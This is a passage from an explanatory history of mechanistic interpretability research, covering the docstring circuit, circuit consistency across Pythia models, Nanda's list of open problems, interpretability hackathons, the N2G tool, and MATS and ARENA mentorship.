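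When both earlier docstring lines contained "param", head 1.4 appears to have used the output of head 0.4 to pick the most recent one. Swapping head 0.4's attention patterns at "load" and "size" in the docstring reversed head 1.4's preference. Swapping the positional embeddings of those two tokens, which are vectors the model adds to mark each token's place, hardly changed where head 1.4 attended. Head 0.4 gives tokens roughly equal attention scores, so each token's share shrinks as there are more tokens to look back on. Its output therefore indicates how far into the text a token is.

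To test the whole circuit, Heimersheim and Janiak replaced the outputs of all other heads with values from corrupted prompts.

| Heads left intact | Correct argument |
|---|---|
| Eight heads in the proposed circuit | 42% |
| The same eight plus 1.0 | 48% |
| The same eight plus 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| The full model | 56% |
| The full model without 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

The full model did better without two of its heads, so a circuit that omits harmful heads can match its accuracy without explaining everything it does. The researchers were confident they had found most of the core mechanism but said the circuit recovered at most half of the model's performance. Their test treated each head as a whole and did not check the specific connections they proposed. *Docstring official*, the documentation for a later implementation of the circuit, notes that the post left some token positions unspecified.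 Other researchers have since tested the circuit statistically.

In the comments, one of them described two pitfalls of patching. If a model needs two heads to work together, patching a single clean activation into a corrupted run won't restore the answer, so neither head will seem to matter. Patching a corrupted activation into a clean run will reveal both. If either head is enough by itself, patching clean activations into a corrupted run will reveal both heads, but patching a corrupted activation into a clean run will reveal neither. He recommended checking both directions. The choice of replacement words also matters. The pair got confusing results when they replaced "param" with "arg", because the model treats "param" specially.

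### Whether findings carry over to larger models

Nanda thought researchers could use small models to find circuits that recur in larger ones and to learn how to reverse-engineer models. Experiments on them give quick feedback, so a beginner can try many ideas in an afternoon. He thought this justified a good deal of work on toy models, but noted that some techniques that worked well on them seemed less effective on larger models.

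The docstring study gives some support to both views. The last two heads in its circuit resemble the name movers in GPT-2 Small. But the researchers chose the task because a three-layer attention-only model failed at it while a deeper one succeeded, and that difference may not reflect a general effect of depth. The circuit seemed to need only three layers, and a three-layer model with MLPs could do the task, so they concluded that the attention-only model's failure was probably a coincidence.

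A model trained for a single task may also solve it much more simply than a general language model does. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2026) trained tiny models from scratch on a symbolic version of the name-prediction task. A two-layer model with one head per layer did about as well as a model with several heads. Redwood's circuit in GPT-2 Small has 26 heads. The difference suggests that much of that circuit's complexity comes from sharing a network with everything else the model has learned.

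In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tested transfer more directly by following circuits for four tasks, including name prediction and Hanna's year comparison, throughout the training of Pythia models. Path patching would have been too slow for so many checkpoints, so they estimated each connection's importance from gradients, which show how a small change in an activation would affect the output. They looked for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the model's performance. They searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and also measured the performance of two larger models.

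Models of different sizes mostly learned a given task after training on a similar amount of text. Induction heads usually appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as name prediction improved or just before. The 70-million-parameter model never learned name prediction.

Individual heads were less stable than performance on the tasks they supported. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance remained steady. An explanation based only on head 4.6 would have become outdated with further training.

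To test whether the overall algorithm stayed the same despite these changes, Tigges and colleagues identified the name-prediction circuit in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model and measured how much the model relied on each step at earlier checkpoints. For example, they compared the effect of ablating the S-inhibition heads' connections to the name movers with the effect of ablating everything that feeds into the name movers. The scores were generally above 50% and stayed stable once the circuit had formed. They were also high in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

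Some details did vary with model size and family. The 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate token heads in its circuit, while the larger ones did, and bigger models tended to have bigger circuits. In GPT-2 Small, the negative name movers made the right answer less likely, but similar heads in Pythia helped because they mostly suppressed the wrong name.

The study by Tigges and colleagues is good evidence that researchers can learn something about a larger model's circuit for a simple task by studying a smaller one. It is weaker evidence for anything else, because the researchers had to choose tasks that small models could do, and all the Pythia models share a similar design and the same training data. With a score just above 50%, other mechanisms that the measure doesn't identify may also be involved. Tigges and colleagues thought it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more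 ways of finding the answer, would show different trends.

*Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* looked at features instead of circuits. It reported that sparse autoencoders found many induction features in GPT-2 Small like those in a two-layer model, along with others that the smaller model lacked. The researchers did not study these features rigorously.

### Tools and models in 2025 and 2026

Joseph Bloom, whom MATS lists as a former maintainer, took over TransformerLens from Nanda for a time. By June 2026, Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson were maintaining it. The number of models it supported had grown from about 40 to more than 9,000, and the recommended interface in version 3 was a new one that leaves a model's original weights unchanged by default. The code for sparse autoencoders had moved to a separate library, SAELens.

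*Mechanistic Interpretability*, an unofficial guide to the field, recommends TransformerLens for beginners and NNsight for models with 405 billion parameters or more. NNsight runs these models on remote computers, so people can access the activations of models far too large for their own hardware.

Small models have also remained in use. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including sizes that EleutherAI added after the original release. It ran them at 4 bytes per parameter, which doubles the memory they need, because of a known problem with the 2-byte numbers used in training. LensLapse offers 20 checkpoints of each of three small Pythia models that can run in a web browser. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists several sets of sparse autoencoders for that model.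 The interpretability company Goodfire has used a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters to test a method for splitting a model's weights into understandable parts.

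## The list of 200 open problems

TransformerLens let newcomers run an experiment in minutes, but they still had to decide which experiments were worth running. In December 2022, Nanda began a series of posts called *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Jess Smith, one of his coauthors on the grokking paper, inspired the series and helped write a rough first draft. The eleven posts are a guide to getting started, an introduction and one post for each of nine areas.

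Nanda wrote mainly for newcomers to the field who didn't know where to start. In each of the nine posts, he explained why he cared about the area, warned of common mistakes, and recommended reading and tools before listing any problems. He also matched well-known papers to the areas that build on them. Someone who had enjoyed Redwood's name-prediction paper, for instance, could go straight to the post on circuits in real language models.

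### Areas and difficulty ratings

A volunteer named Kunvar later put the problems into a searchable table on the website Coda, under the title *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The table has 339 rows, well over the 200 Nanda advertised.

| Area | Rows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | Reverse-engineer one neuron in a one-layer model |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | How does a model turn "Katy Johnson <" into "katy_johnson"? |
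| Algorithmic tasks | 33 | Work out how a small network sorts a list |
| Superposition and neurons with mixed meanings | 45 | How does an induction head store which of 50,000 tokens to copy in only 64 dimensions? |
| Changes during training | 38 | Why does a network learning five-digit addition improve in a separate jump for each digit? |
| Techniques and tools | 59 | Find cases where ablation gives a misleading answer |
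| Image models | 18 | Do curve detectors appear suddenly during training? |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | Why does an agent in a simple game cut down trees unsustainably fast? |
| Features in language models | 63 | Find neurons that separate "bat" the animal from "bat" the sports equipment |

Nanda also rated each problem's difficulty from A to D:

| Rating | What Nanda expected | Example |
|---|---|---|
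| A | A few days to two weeks, after learning the basics | Sorting a list of fixed length |
| B | At least several weeks, but approachable for a beginner | Completing three-letter acronyms |
| C | Possibly a two- to three-month internship project | Predicting when grokking will happen |
| D | Only a rough idea, which needs a lot of planning first | Testing whether smooth improvement in large models is the sum of many tiny jumps |

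He called the ratings, and especially the time estimates, very rough guesses. Many problems have a range of ratings, such as B to C, because they have an easy and a hard version. About a fifth of the rows in the Coda table have an A, and none of those concern image models or reinforcement learning.

### Three of the problems

For the sorting problem, the researcher trains a small transformer on sequences such as "START 4 6 2 9 MID 2 4 6 9", and it has to produce the sorted list after "MID". Once the network can sort lists it has not seen, the researcher looks at where its attention heads attend. It might have learned to attend to the smallest number above the one it has just written, and copy it. After writing 4, it would attend to 6. Comparing attention scores for every pair of numbers would show whether a head follows this rule, and ablating the head would show whether the network depends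 on it. The rule fails on a list with two 4s because it skips the second one, so a full solution also has to explain how the network handles repeats.

The acronym problem uses a pretrained language model. After "The Acrobatic Circus Group (ACG) and the Ringmaster Friendship Union (", the model should write "RFU". The researcher first has to check that the model can do this and see how it splits acronyms into tokens. The researcher could then try activation patching with a second prompt in which "Comedy" replaces "Friendship". If both prompts end in "(R", the correct next letter is F in the first and C in the second, and patching shows which heads carry the difference. It doesn't show how those heads find the right word. They might count words or look for the word that follows "Ringmaster", much as the docstring model had two ways to find an argument. Telling the two methods apart would take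 more prompts, and testing the circuit would mean ablating everything outside it.

Predicting grokking is harder because nobody had a method to start from. Nanda's two loss measures use the key frequencies of the finished network, so they can't forecast grokking. A researcher would need a quantity that can be computed partway through training and indicates when accuracy on unseen data will jump. One candidate is how far the embedding has concentrated on a few frequencies, whichever ones they are. The researcher would also need to test the forecast on many new networks, including some that never grok. Nanda listed predicting grokking without any information from later in training as a bonus.

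### How the list changed entry to the field

The list gave researchers questions they would normally have to find themselves, and it often suggested a method or a first experiment. One A-rated problem is to check whether Redwood's name-prediction circuit also appears in Stanford's replicas of GPT-2, and Nanda told readers they could copy Redwood's code almost exactly. Another, rated B to C, is to find a task that a model can do but a model with one fewer layer cannot. Nanda suggested running both models on a lot of text and comparing the probabilities they give each token.

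The companion guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, covers the skills people need before trying a problem. Nanda advised newcomers not to spend months reading papers before writing any code. He thought they could learn something about whether they enjoyed the field from about 20 hours of work. He also wrote a 33,000-word explainer of the field's terms and built Neuroscope, a website that shows the texts that most activate each neuron in several language models.

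None of this gave beginners someone to check their work. Nanda thought research was easy to start but hard to learn to do well without a mentor. He could supervise only a few people himself, so he suggested contacting junior researchers, such as PhD students, and pointed readers to two Discord servers. He also told them to count a failed project as a success if they had learned from it.

### The shared spreadsheet

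Soon after the series began, Jay Bailey made the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* to put all the problems in one place and sort them by difficulty. He also wanted to help people find collaborators and avoid repeating one another's work. One column is for finished posts, papers and other documents, and another is for people who are working on a problem or would like to. Bailey asked these people to date their entries so that others could tell which were recent. They submitted entries as comments, which he approved. Kunvar's Coda version has an extra column where people can ask for collaborators or mentors.

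Some entries show which work took up a problem:

- **Continuing a sequence, such as "Monday, Tuesday" (B).** Bailey's sheet links the forum post *Mechanistically Interpreting Time in GPT-2 Small*, a paper that continued its work on heads that output the next item, and a hackathon project comparing number words with digits.
- **Adding or subtracting five-digit numbers (B).** The link is to Philip Quirke's explanation of how a transformer adds, from October 2023. The same explanation appears under a C-rated problem about addition in larger models, next to two forum posts on two-digit subtraction.
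- **Sorting a list of fixed length (A).** The link is to a code repository called *One Attention Head Is All You Need*.
- **Choosing the right pronoun (B).** Someone published a preliminary circuit for predicting gendered pronouns in GPT-2 Small.

### Counting the solved problems

In July 2023, a user of the prediction site Manifold opened a small play-money market, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). At the time, 12 problems had something listed under existing work. The forecast was 23% at one point. After the market closed, its creator counted 29 problems with existing work, 28 in Bailey's spreadsheet and one only in the Coda table. That is 14.5% of the 200, which the creator rounded down to 14%.

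The list's creator called these problems solved, but an entry under "existing work" shows only that someone added a link. The person who entered the hackathon project in the Coda table described it as rushed and crude. Another entry offers a partial solution to the modular subtraction problem, and a third links to a paper that "may tackle" the problem. The count also includes Quirke's explanation of addition twice.

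The count also leaves out some work, because it relies on people to report what they did. For example, Heimersheim and Janiak's search for their docstring task closely matches the problem about adding a layer, but the spreadsheet lists nothing under that problem. It also lists nothing under a problem about what negative name movers do outside the name-prediction task, although researchers mentored by Nanda had studied this for head 10.7.

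The percentage also depends on how one counts the problems. With 339 as the total, 29 is under 9%, but that total is too high because some rows only suggest a starting point for the problem above them. Even an accurate count would not measure the list's effect, because some researchers would have worked on these questions without it. For instance, Nanda supervised the docstring study, so he could have suggested such a search in person.

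### Whether newcomers chose the same easy problems

A public list with difficulty ratings might send many beginners to the same few easy problems. The spreadsheet offers some support for this worry. In a version with notes as late as May 2025, the first three areas contain 94 problems. It lists existing work for at least six of the 17 problems with a rating of A or a range starting at A, and for ten of the 77 harder ones. But easy problems are also easier to finish, so these numbers don't show that more people attempted them.

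The differences between areas are just as large. At least ten of the 33 algorithmic problems had existing work, compared with six of the 38 on circuits in real language models and none of the 23 on toy language models. Nanda had described algorithmic tasks as easier and less useful, but good for practice. He later considered such research largely exhausted. If the entries are representative, newcomers worked on the practice problems more often than on the research those problems were meant to prepare them for.

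Nanda's reasons for writing the list partly answer the objection. He valued a small project for what it taught the person doing it, whether or not the result was new. An easy problem can also lead to a harder one. The spreadsheet's entry on finding the larger of two numbers lists later work on finding the maximum of a whole list, and an attempt to formalize it in Coq, a program for checking mathematical proofs.

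Some duplication is also useful, as when Stander's team repeated Chughtai's setup and reached a different explanation. But a beginner who repeats an exercise without publishing it doesn't help other researchers in this way.

Nanda also conceded that he saw some skew toward mechanistic interpretability among effective altruists who wanted to work on AI safety. He still wanted more people working on it, and on every other area of safety research.

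### Out of date by 2024

On 19 July 2024, Nanda added a note to the series saying that it was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. He noted, for example, that it did not discuss sparse autoencoders, which he by then considered one of the more interesting areas. The list has 45 rows on superposition, but he wrote it before sparse autoencoders became the popular tool for studying superposition.

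People kept using the list, and at least five more signed up for problems in the spreadsheet between August 2024 and May 2025. Some of the old questions were also still open and worth a paper. One B-rated problem was to train a tiny attention-only model on a simplified name-prediction task and compare its solution with GPT-2 Small's. Adhikari published a study of such models in 2026.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, agreed that Nanda's list had been very useful to people entering the field, but thought many of its ideas were no longer at the frontier of research. Apollo's interpretability team had just finished several projects and had more ideas for new ones than it could pursue, so it published a list of them.

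### The 2025 review of open problems

Nanda chose and rated his problems by his own taste and published them as forum posts. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with the same title as Kunvar's table, for the field as a whole. It appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* and combines the views of about 30 researchers from 18 organizations. According to a summary of the review on LessWrong, Apollo Research put these views together on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, and they don't necessarily represent what any single author thinks.

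Nanda is one of the review's 29 authors. So are Chughtai and Heimersheim, whom he had supervised in MATS.

Sharkey and colleagues group the problems by what the field needs: better concepts and methods, ways to apply them to particular scientific and engineering goals, and answers to the social questions the work raises. These problems are much broader than those on Nanda's list. A beginner who wanted to help improve the field's methods would still have to find a question small enough to test, such as whether ablation gives the wrong result for a particular attention head.

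## Interpretability hackathons

Newcomers could find problems to work on in Nanda's list. Apart Research, an AI safety research lab, also gave them a deadline, teammates and quick feedback. Its Alignment Jams are hackathons that run for about 48 hours, from Friday evening to Sunday. Anyone can enter, alone or in a small team, by submitting a short report on a question of their choice.

### The jams

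The first interpretability jam ran from 11 to 13 November 2022, online and at sites in Paris, London, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta. Nanda opened it with a 90-minute talk on TransformerLens, and Apart supplied starter code so teams could start experimenting right away. *Results from the interpretability hackathon* (Kran and Nanda, 2022) reports 147 sign-ups, about 70 people who submitted work, 25 entries and $2,200 in prizes.

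Entrants first rated one another's projects. According to the Alignment Jam (2022) event page, each person had to rate five assigned projects before choosing others to rate. The criteria were novelty, generality, reproducibility, contribution to interpretability, and relevance to AI safety, which counted double. Nanda and Esben Kran of Apart then picked the winners.

Apart Research ran a smaller jam on AI testing that December, with 11 projects by 34 people, and returned to interpretability on 20 January 2023. *Identifying semantic neurons, mechanistic circuits & interpretability web apps* (Kran and Nanda, 2023) reported 15 entries, 11 sites and another $2,200 in prizes. This time, teams could take ideas from Nanda's list of open problems.

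Another interpretability jam followed in April 2023. LessWrong's *Alignment Jam* page collects posts from this and other events, including a post on superposition and dropout, and solutions to two challenges set by the researcher Stephen Casper. It also lists a hackathon on computational mechanics in June 2024. The page doesn't give attendance figures for the later events.

### The neuron that predicts "an"

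Joseph Miller, an engineer, and Clement Neo, a third-year undergraduate, spent the January jam at a London site investigating how GPT-2 predicts whether "a" or "an" comes next. The correct article depends on the word after it, which GPT-2 has not yet produced because it generates one token at a time.

In "We Found An Neuron in GPT-2", Joseph Miller and Clement Neo studied how the model chooses between "a" and "an". They stopped using GPT-2 Small because they couldn't find a prompt that made "an" its top prediction. GPT-2 Large gave "an" a probability of 64% after the prompt "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...". When they changed "apple" to "lemon", the model gave "a" a higher probability than "an".

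To find where the model chooses between "a" and "an", they used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer. The score of "an" relative to "a" jumped after the MLP in layer 31. They then patched activations from the apple prompt into the lemon prompt. Patching the whole MLP recovered 49% of the original logit difference, and patching only neuron 892 recovered 50%, so the MLP's other neurons contributed nothing useful on this prompt.

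Neuron 892's weights suggest how it works. When a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of a fixed vector w to the residual stream. Miller and Neo measured each neuron's "congruence" with a token, the dot product w · e, where e is the token's embedding. GPT-2 also uses these embeddings to turn the residual stream into logits, so a neuron that has high congruence with a token directly raises that token's logit. Neuron 892 had far higher congruence with "an" than any other neuron.

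A single pair of prompts can't show what a neuron does in general. In the forum post *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, published about three weeks after the jam, Miller and Neo also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The model's top prediction was "an" more often when the neuron was more active, and always at the highest activations. The trend was noisy, perhaps because other neurons also promote "an". Overall, "an" was the top prediction only 1,500 times, though it appeared 12,000 times in the text.

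Nanda, commenting on Miller and Neo's original entry, found the patching result the most convincing part. He pointed out that they had reversed the sign of the neuron's activation when they meant to ablate it. He also asked how many things they had tried, and suggested repeating the experiment on other models and looking at the neuron's activation on unrelated text. The test on 10 million tokens addressed the last suggestion. The post still doesn't explain how the model predicts that the next word will start with a vowel.

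In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) then looked for the attention heads that activate such neurons. In each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large, they chose the 40 neurons with the highest congruence with any token, and found 20 texts that strongly activated each one. For each text, they took the dot product of each earlier head's output with the neuron's input weights, which measures how much the head activates the neuron.

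Some heads did this only in particular contexts. One activated a neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as", but not in "such as". To study many heads, the researchers had GPT-4 describe when a head was active, then use the description to predict whether the head would be active on new texts. The average score was 0.575, while random guessing would give about 0.5, so the typical description helped little. Ablating a head lowered the probability of the token more on texts where the head was active. The effect was small, possibly because other heads compensated.

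### From trimmed examples to N2G

The texts that most activate a neuron are often long, and much of each text may be irrelevant to the activation. For his November entry, Alex Foote wrote a program that removed words from a text to find the shortest piece that still activated the neuron in much the same way. It then used BERT to suggest replacements for the remaining words. One neuron responded to markup for figure references. Its activation was 2.90 on a string that started with ".](", and removing the ".]" reduced it to 0.04.

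Nanda was enthusiastic but noticed a basic mistake. Foote's program also trimmed and replaced words after the most active token, even though later words can't affect the neuron's activation on that token.

Foote turned the entry into a tool called Neuron to Graph, or N2G, with Nanda, Kran and two other researchers. As described by Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, it discards the text after the most active token and then works in four steps:

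1. Start with the most active token, and add the tokens before it one at a time until the activation is at least half of what it was in the full text.
2. Mask each remaining token in turn. If the activation falls from a to a′, the token's importance is 1 − a′/a.
3. Use BERT to suggest replacements for the important tokens, and run the new texts through the model.
4. Combine the texts into a graph. Each path starts at a token that activates the neuron and goes backward through the context it needs, with a wildcard wherever the exact token doesn't matter.

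Researchers can then use the graph to predict where the neuron will fire, or activate strongly, in new text. For each token, the program checks whether that token and the ones before it match a path. For example, one graph predicts that a neuron will fire on "except" if one of several particular words comes before it. Researchers can compare these predictions with the neuron's real activations, which is harder to do with a label such as "software licensing".

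In a second paper, *Neuron to Graph* (N2G), Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) built graphs for all 18,432 neurons in a six-layer model, which took about 48 hours on a single T4, Colab's free GPU. They built each graph from ten of the 20 texts that most activated the neuron and tested it on the other ten. They measured precision (the share of predicted firings that were real), recall (the share of real firings that the graph predicted) and F1, which combines the two. They compared N2G with a list of tokens on which the neuron had fired, and with a list that also required the five preceding tokens to match.

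| Layer | N2G precision | N2G recall | N2G F1 | F1, token list | F1, token and five before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

(The F1 scores are averages over neurons, so they can be lower than both the average precision and the average recall.)

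N2G beat both lists in every layer, but its graphs for later layers produced many false positives. Neurons in those layers tend to respond to broader ideas that many different words can express, while N2G matches exact tokens. The test was also fairly easy because it used only texts that strongly activate the neuron, and a model with an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret.

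N2G remained in use after the model it was built for had fallen out of use. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used an improved version to score how easy features were to explain. N2G can express less than an explanation in English but takes much less compute to run. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) used N2G to look for patterns in features of a model's reasoning steps.

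### A circuit for "he" and "she"

Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer got further in the January jam by using existing software that automated much of the work. They studied how GPT-2 Small predicts "he" after "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't". Their main tool, ACDC, searches for a circuit by patching the connections between a model's parts and dropping those that affect the output by less than a chosen threshold. For the comparison prompts, they replaced the name with the gender-neutral "That person".

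They reported a circuit that achieved 65% of the full model's performance with 5% of its attention heads, counting each head separately at each token position. Nanda thought the 5% made the result look better than it was, because most positions in the sentence probably don't matter for the task. He also objected to the comparison prompts. Replacing "Dave" with "That person" removes the name as well as the gender, so the circuit could include heads that merely find a name. He would have used a name of the opposite gender.

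*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, included the project as an example of new research with the tool. In this version of the circuit, heads 4.3 and 6.0 move information from the name to "is", where the MLP in layer 7 processes it. Heads 9.7 and 10.9 then use the result to predict the pronoun. The heads' attention patterns fit this account, but the paper presents the evidence as qualitative, and its aim was to show what ACDC could find. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) later used ACDC and two other methods to study the related question of gender bias in the same model.

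### What became of the November entries

At least two of the 25 entries from November, Foote's and one on editing facts in language models, led to papers. This count comes from comparing the titles and usernames in Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon* with posts on LessWrong's *Alignment Jam* and *Apart Research* tag pages, and with papers by the winners on the same subjects. It could miss entrants who published under a new title or without using either tag.

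In the editing entry, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and Hölscher tested ROME, a method that changes a model's weights to replace one fact with another. ROME's developers had a measure of whether an edit disturbed unrelated facts, but the team found that it missed a serious problem. After they edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome, the model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome".

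One such example shows that the measure has a gap, but not how often the problem occurs. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) extended the standard benchmark to catch these side effects and found that recent editing methods often caused them. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) tested ROME on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. When the edited subject appeared in the prompt, the model wrongly gave the edited answer in more than half of cases.

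Another winning entry, by Sato, Mukobi and Govil, studied the backup name movers in Redwood's circuit. They reported that these heads behaved similarly regardless of the method used to ablate the main name movers, and that the backups had backups of their own. Nanda found the second result especially exciting and wanted to know why it happened. The entry has no clear successor, though people still study the backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads by how much their importance grows after the main name movers are removed. This method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model.

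One of the other November entries investigated why the speech model Whisper repeats itself during silence, and another used altered images to change how an agent played an Atari game. When submitting their January projects, five teams said they wanted to work toward publication, eight (including Miller and Neo) said maybe, and two said no (Alignment Jam, 2023).

### What fits into a weekend

Participants had less than the full 48 hours to work on their projects. At Apart's earlier jam on language models, the average was 17 hours. That is enough to find a counterexample, as the ROME team did, or to build a prototype, but it leaves little time to check whether the prototype's results are right.

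Michelle Lo's January entry was a program that looked for neurons responding to words with related meanings and asked GPT-3 to describe what the words had in common. When Nanda looked at one of these neurons, he found that it responded to the "1" in "Page: 1" in a particular document format, which was much more specific than the description. Another team trained a network to play Connect Four and reported finding human concepts in its activations. Nanda liked the idea but didn't think the team had made much progress.

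Peer raters had four hours to rate their five assigned projects, or 48 minutes each, which is too short to repeat most experiments. Foote's first paper came five months after his entry, and both it and the editing paper had coauthors at Apart and at universities. Neo's later study, which covered five models from two families, appeared a year after the jam.

### Effects on participants

Apart's survey after the November jam received 28 responses. On average, respondents put their chance of working on interpretability at 60%, up from 52.5% before the event, and rated their likelihood of recommending the jam to friends interested in AI safety at 9 out of 10. The organizers had reported a larger increase, 12.5%, after the language-model jam, but that figure was for the chance of working on AI alignment in general, and only 15 people had submitted projects.

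Both figures are self-reported, and neither shows what people did later. The November respondents may also have been more enthusiastic than those who didn't answer, and many were already considering the field. A few later careers are easier to check. Foote and the editing paper's two lead authors listed Apart as an affiliation in 2023, and Neo was joint lead author of the 2024 paper.

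## Mentorship programs: MATS and ARENA

Foote and the fact-editing team needed months of further work to turn their promising results from weekend hackathons into papers. Newcomers who wanted more time and closer supervision could learn the technical basics in ARENA's course, then spend several months on research with a mentor through MATS.

### Learning by building

In 2022, Redwood Research ran the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), where participants learned how neural networks work by programming them from scratch. ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) later took a similar approach and put its materials online.

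Callum McDougall wrote ARENA's interpretability tutorials, in which students fill in missing functions in supplied code and run tests to check their answers. Students first write a transformer like GPT-2. They then learn to read a trained model's activations, look at what individual attention heads do, and patch activations from one run into another. In other exercises, they reproduce published work, such as Redwood's name-prediction circuit and Nanda's grokking analysis.

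Exercises like these have known answers, so a student whose circuit differs from Redwood's knows to look for a bug. A researcher with a new circuit can't tell as easily whether it is a bug or a discovery. By 2025, Nanda was advising newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on small projects lasting one to five days each. After that, he suggested working in sprints of one or two weeks and continuing only the projects that went well. He also urged them to find a mentor. When he started supervising people, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made.

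### Ten weeks with a mentor

MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, covers interpretability along with other kinds of AI safety research. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes its fifth program, which took 63 scholars from 429 applicants and had 20 or 23 mentors (the retrospective gives both numbers). According to MATS, about 90 scholars and 40 mentors took part in summer 2024. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the program's alumni survey, reports about 120 participants and 100 mentors for summer 2026. About 2,200 people applied that year, so roughly one in 18 got an offer, compared with one in seven in winter 2023–24.

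The main part of the winter program ran for ten weeks in Berkeley, from 8 January to 15 March 2024. Mentors met their scholars at least once a week, and the median scholar reported two hours of contact a week. Research managers employed by MATS also checked in with most scholars, asked what was holding up their projects, and passed concerns on to the mentors. Halfway through, each scholar wrote a plan that named a risk from AI and explained how their project might reduce it. At the end, scholars gave ten-minute talks to one another and to local researchers.

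Mentorship was the most valuable part of the program for 38% of scholars, but how much help scholars got depended on the mentor. One scholar praised a mentor who read daily updates and sent ideas several times a week. Another, whose mentor worked remotely, had one 20- to 30-minute meeting a week near the end and did the project mostly alone.

Ten weeks was often too short to finish a paper. Fifty scholars applied for a funded extension from April to July 2024, and MATS accepted 36. It considered mentors' recommendations, research plans, and whether applicants had secured outside funding. Many of the extension scholars said they produced work they could show to other people during this period. By 2026, the extension lasted 6 to 12 months, according to MATS's *Winter 2026*.

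### How Nanda chose and supervised his scholars

Mentors in the winter program chose their own scholars. Nanda asked applicants to spend about 10 hours, and no more than 16, on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and show him their progress. He accepted 30 people into an online training phase that began on 20 November 2023, and 10 of them went on to the ten-week program.

For the first three weeks, trainees watched Nanda do research live, attended his lectures and worked on research problems together, often programming in pairs. They also read papers, including *A Mathematical Framework* and Redwood's name-prediction study, and debated whether mechanistic interpretability was useful. They then worked in pairs on a two-week research sprint. Nanda based his decisions mainly on these sprints, and the successful pairs continued their projects in Berkeley.

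This process tests people on work similar to what they would be doing, so a good project can make up for a weak résumé. Nanda said this was why he made the application so demanding. His four most recent cohorts as of August 2025 included nine current or recent PhD students in machine learning, seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and two financial traders. Of his eight scholars that summer, five had little previous experience of mechanistic interpretability. But the task also takes many hours of unpaid work, which is harder for applicants with full-time jobs.

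Two thirds of the winter trainees did not go on to the main program. Jay Bailey, who made the spreadsheet of Nanda's open problems, had also not gone on to it after training a year earlier. He said the training had still helped him decide whether to pursue mechanistic interpretability in the long term. In summer 2025, five people whom Nanda didn't take beyond the training found other mentors in MATS, and Nanda helped eight to ten people write papers based on their sprints. Arthur Conmy, one of Nanda's former scholars, now also mentors for MATS. In MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, he says he will interview people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't get to work with.

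During the main program, Nanda met with each pair of scholars for 90 minutes a week and answered some questions on Slack. The scholars ran the experiments and made most day-to-day decisions. He helped them choose a problem, recognize when to abandon it, design cleaner experiments and think of other explanations for their results. He called this lending them his research taste. Former scholars told him that he was good at finding flaws and keeping people motivated, but that he expected them to work independently and could be blunt.

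### Copy suppression

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small had puzzled the Redwood team because it lowered the score of the right name. *Copy Suppression*, a study by researchers whom Nanda mentored, explains this as one case of something the head does on all kinds of text:

1. Earlier parts of the model raise the score of a token that already appears in the text.
2. The head attends to that earlier appearance, because its query reflects what the model is about to predict.
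3. The head then lowers the token's score.

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the name mover heads in layer 9 copy "Mary" into the prediction. Head 10.7, one layer later, attends to "Mary" and partly reverses this. Copying is often but not always a good guess, which fits the Redwood team's suggestion that such heads make the model less confident.

The explanation also helps account for Redwood's finding that removing all three main name movers hardly hurt the model's performance. With less copying to suppress, head 10.7 pushes "Mary" down less, which makes up for part of the loss. This alone doesn't explain why the head then began to favor "Mary".

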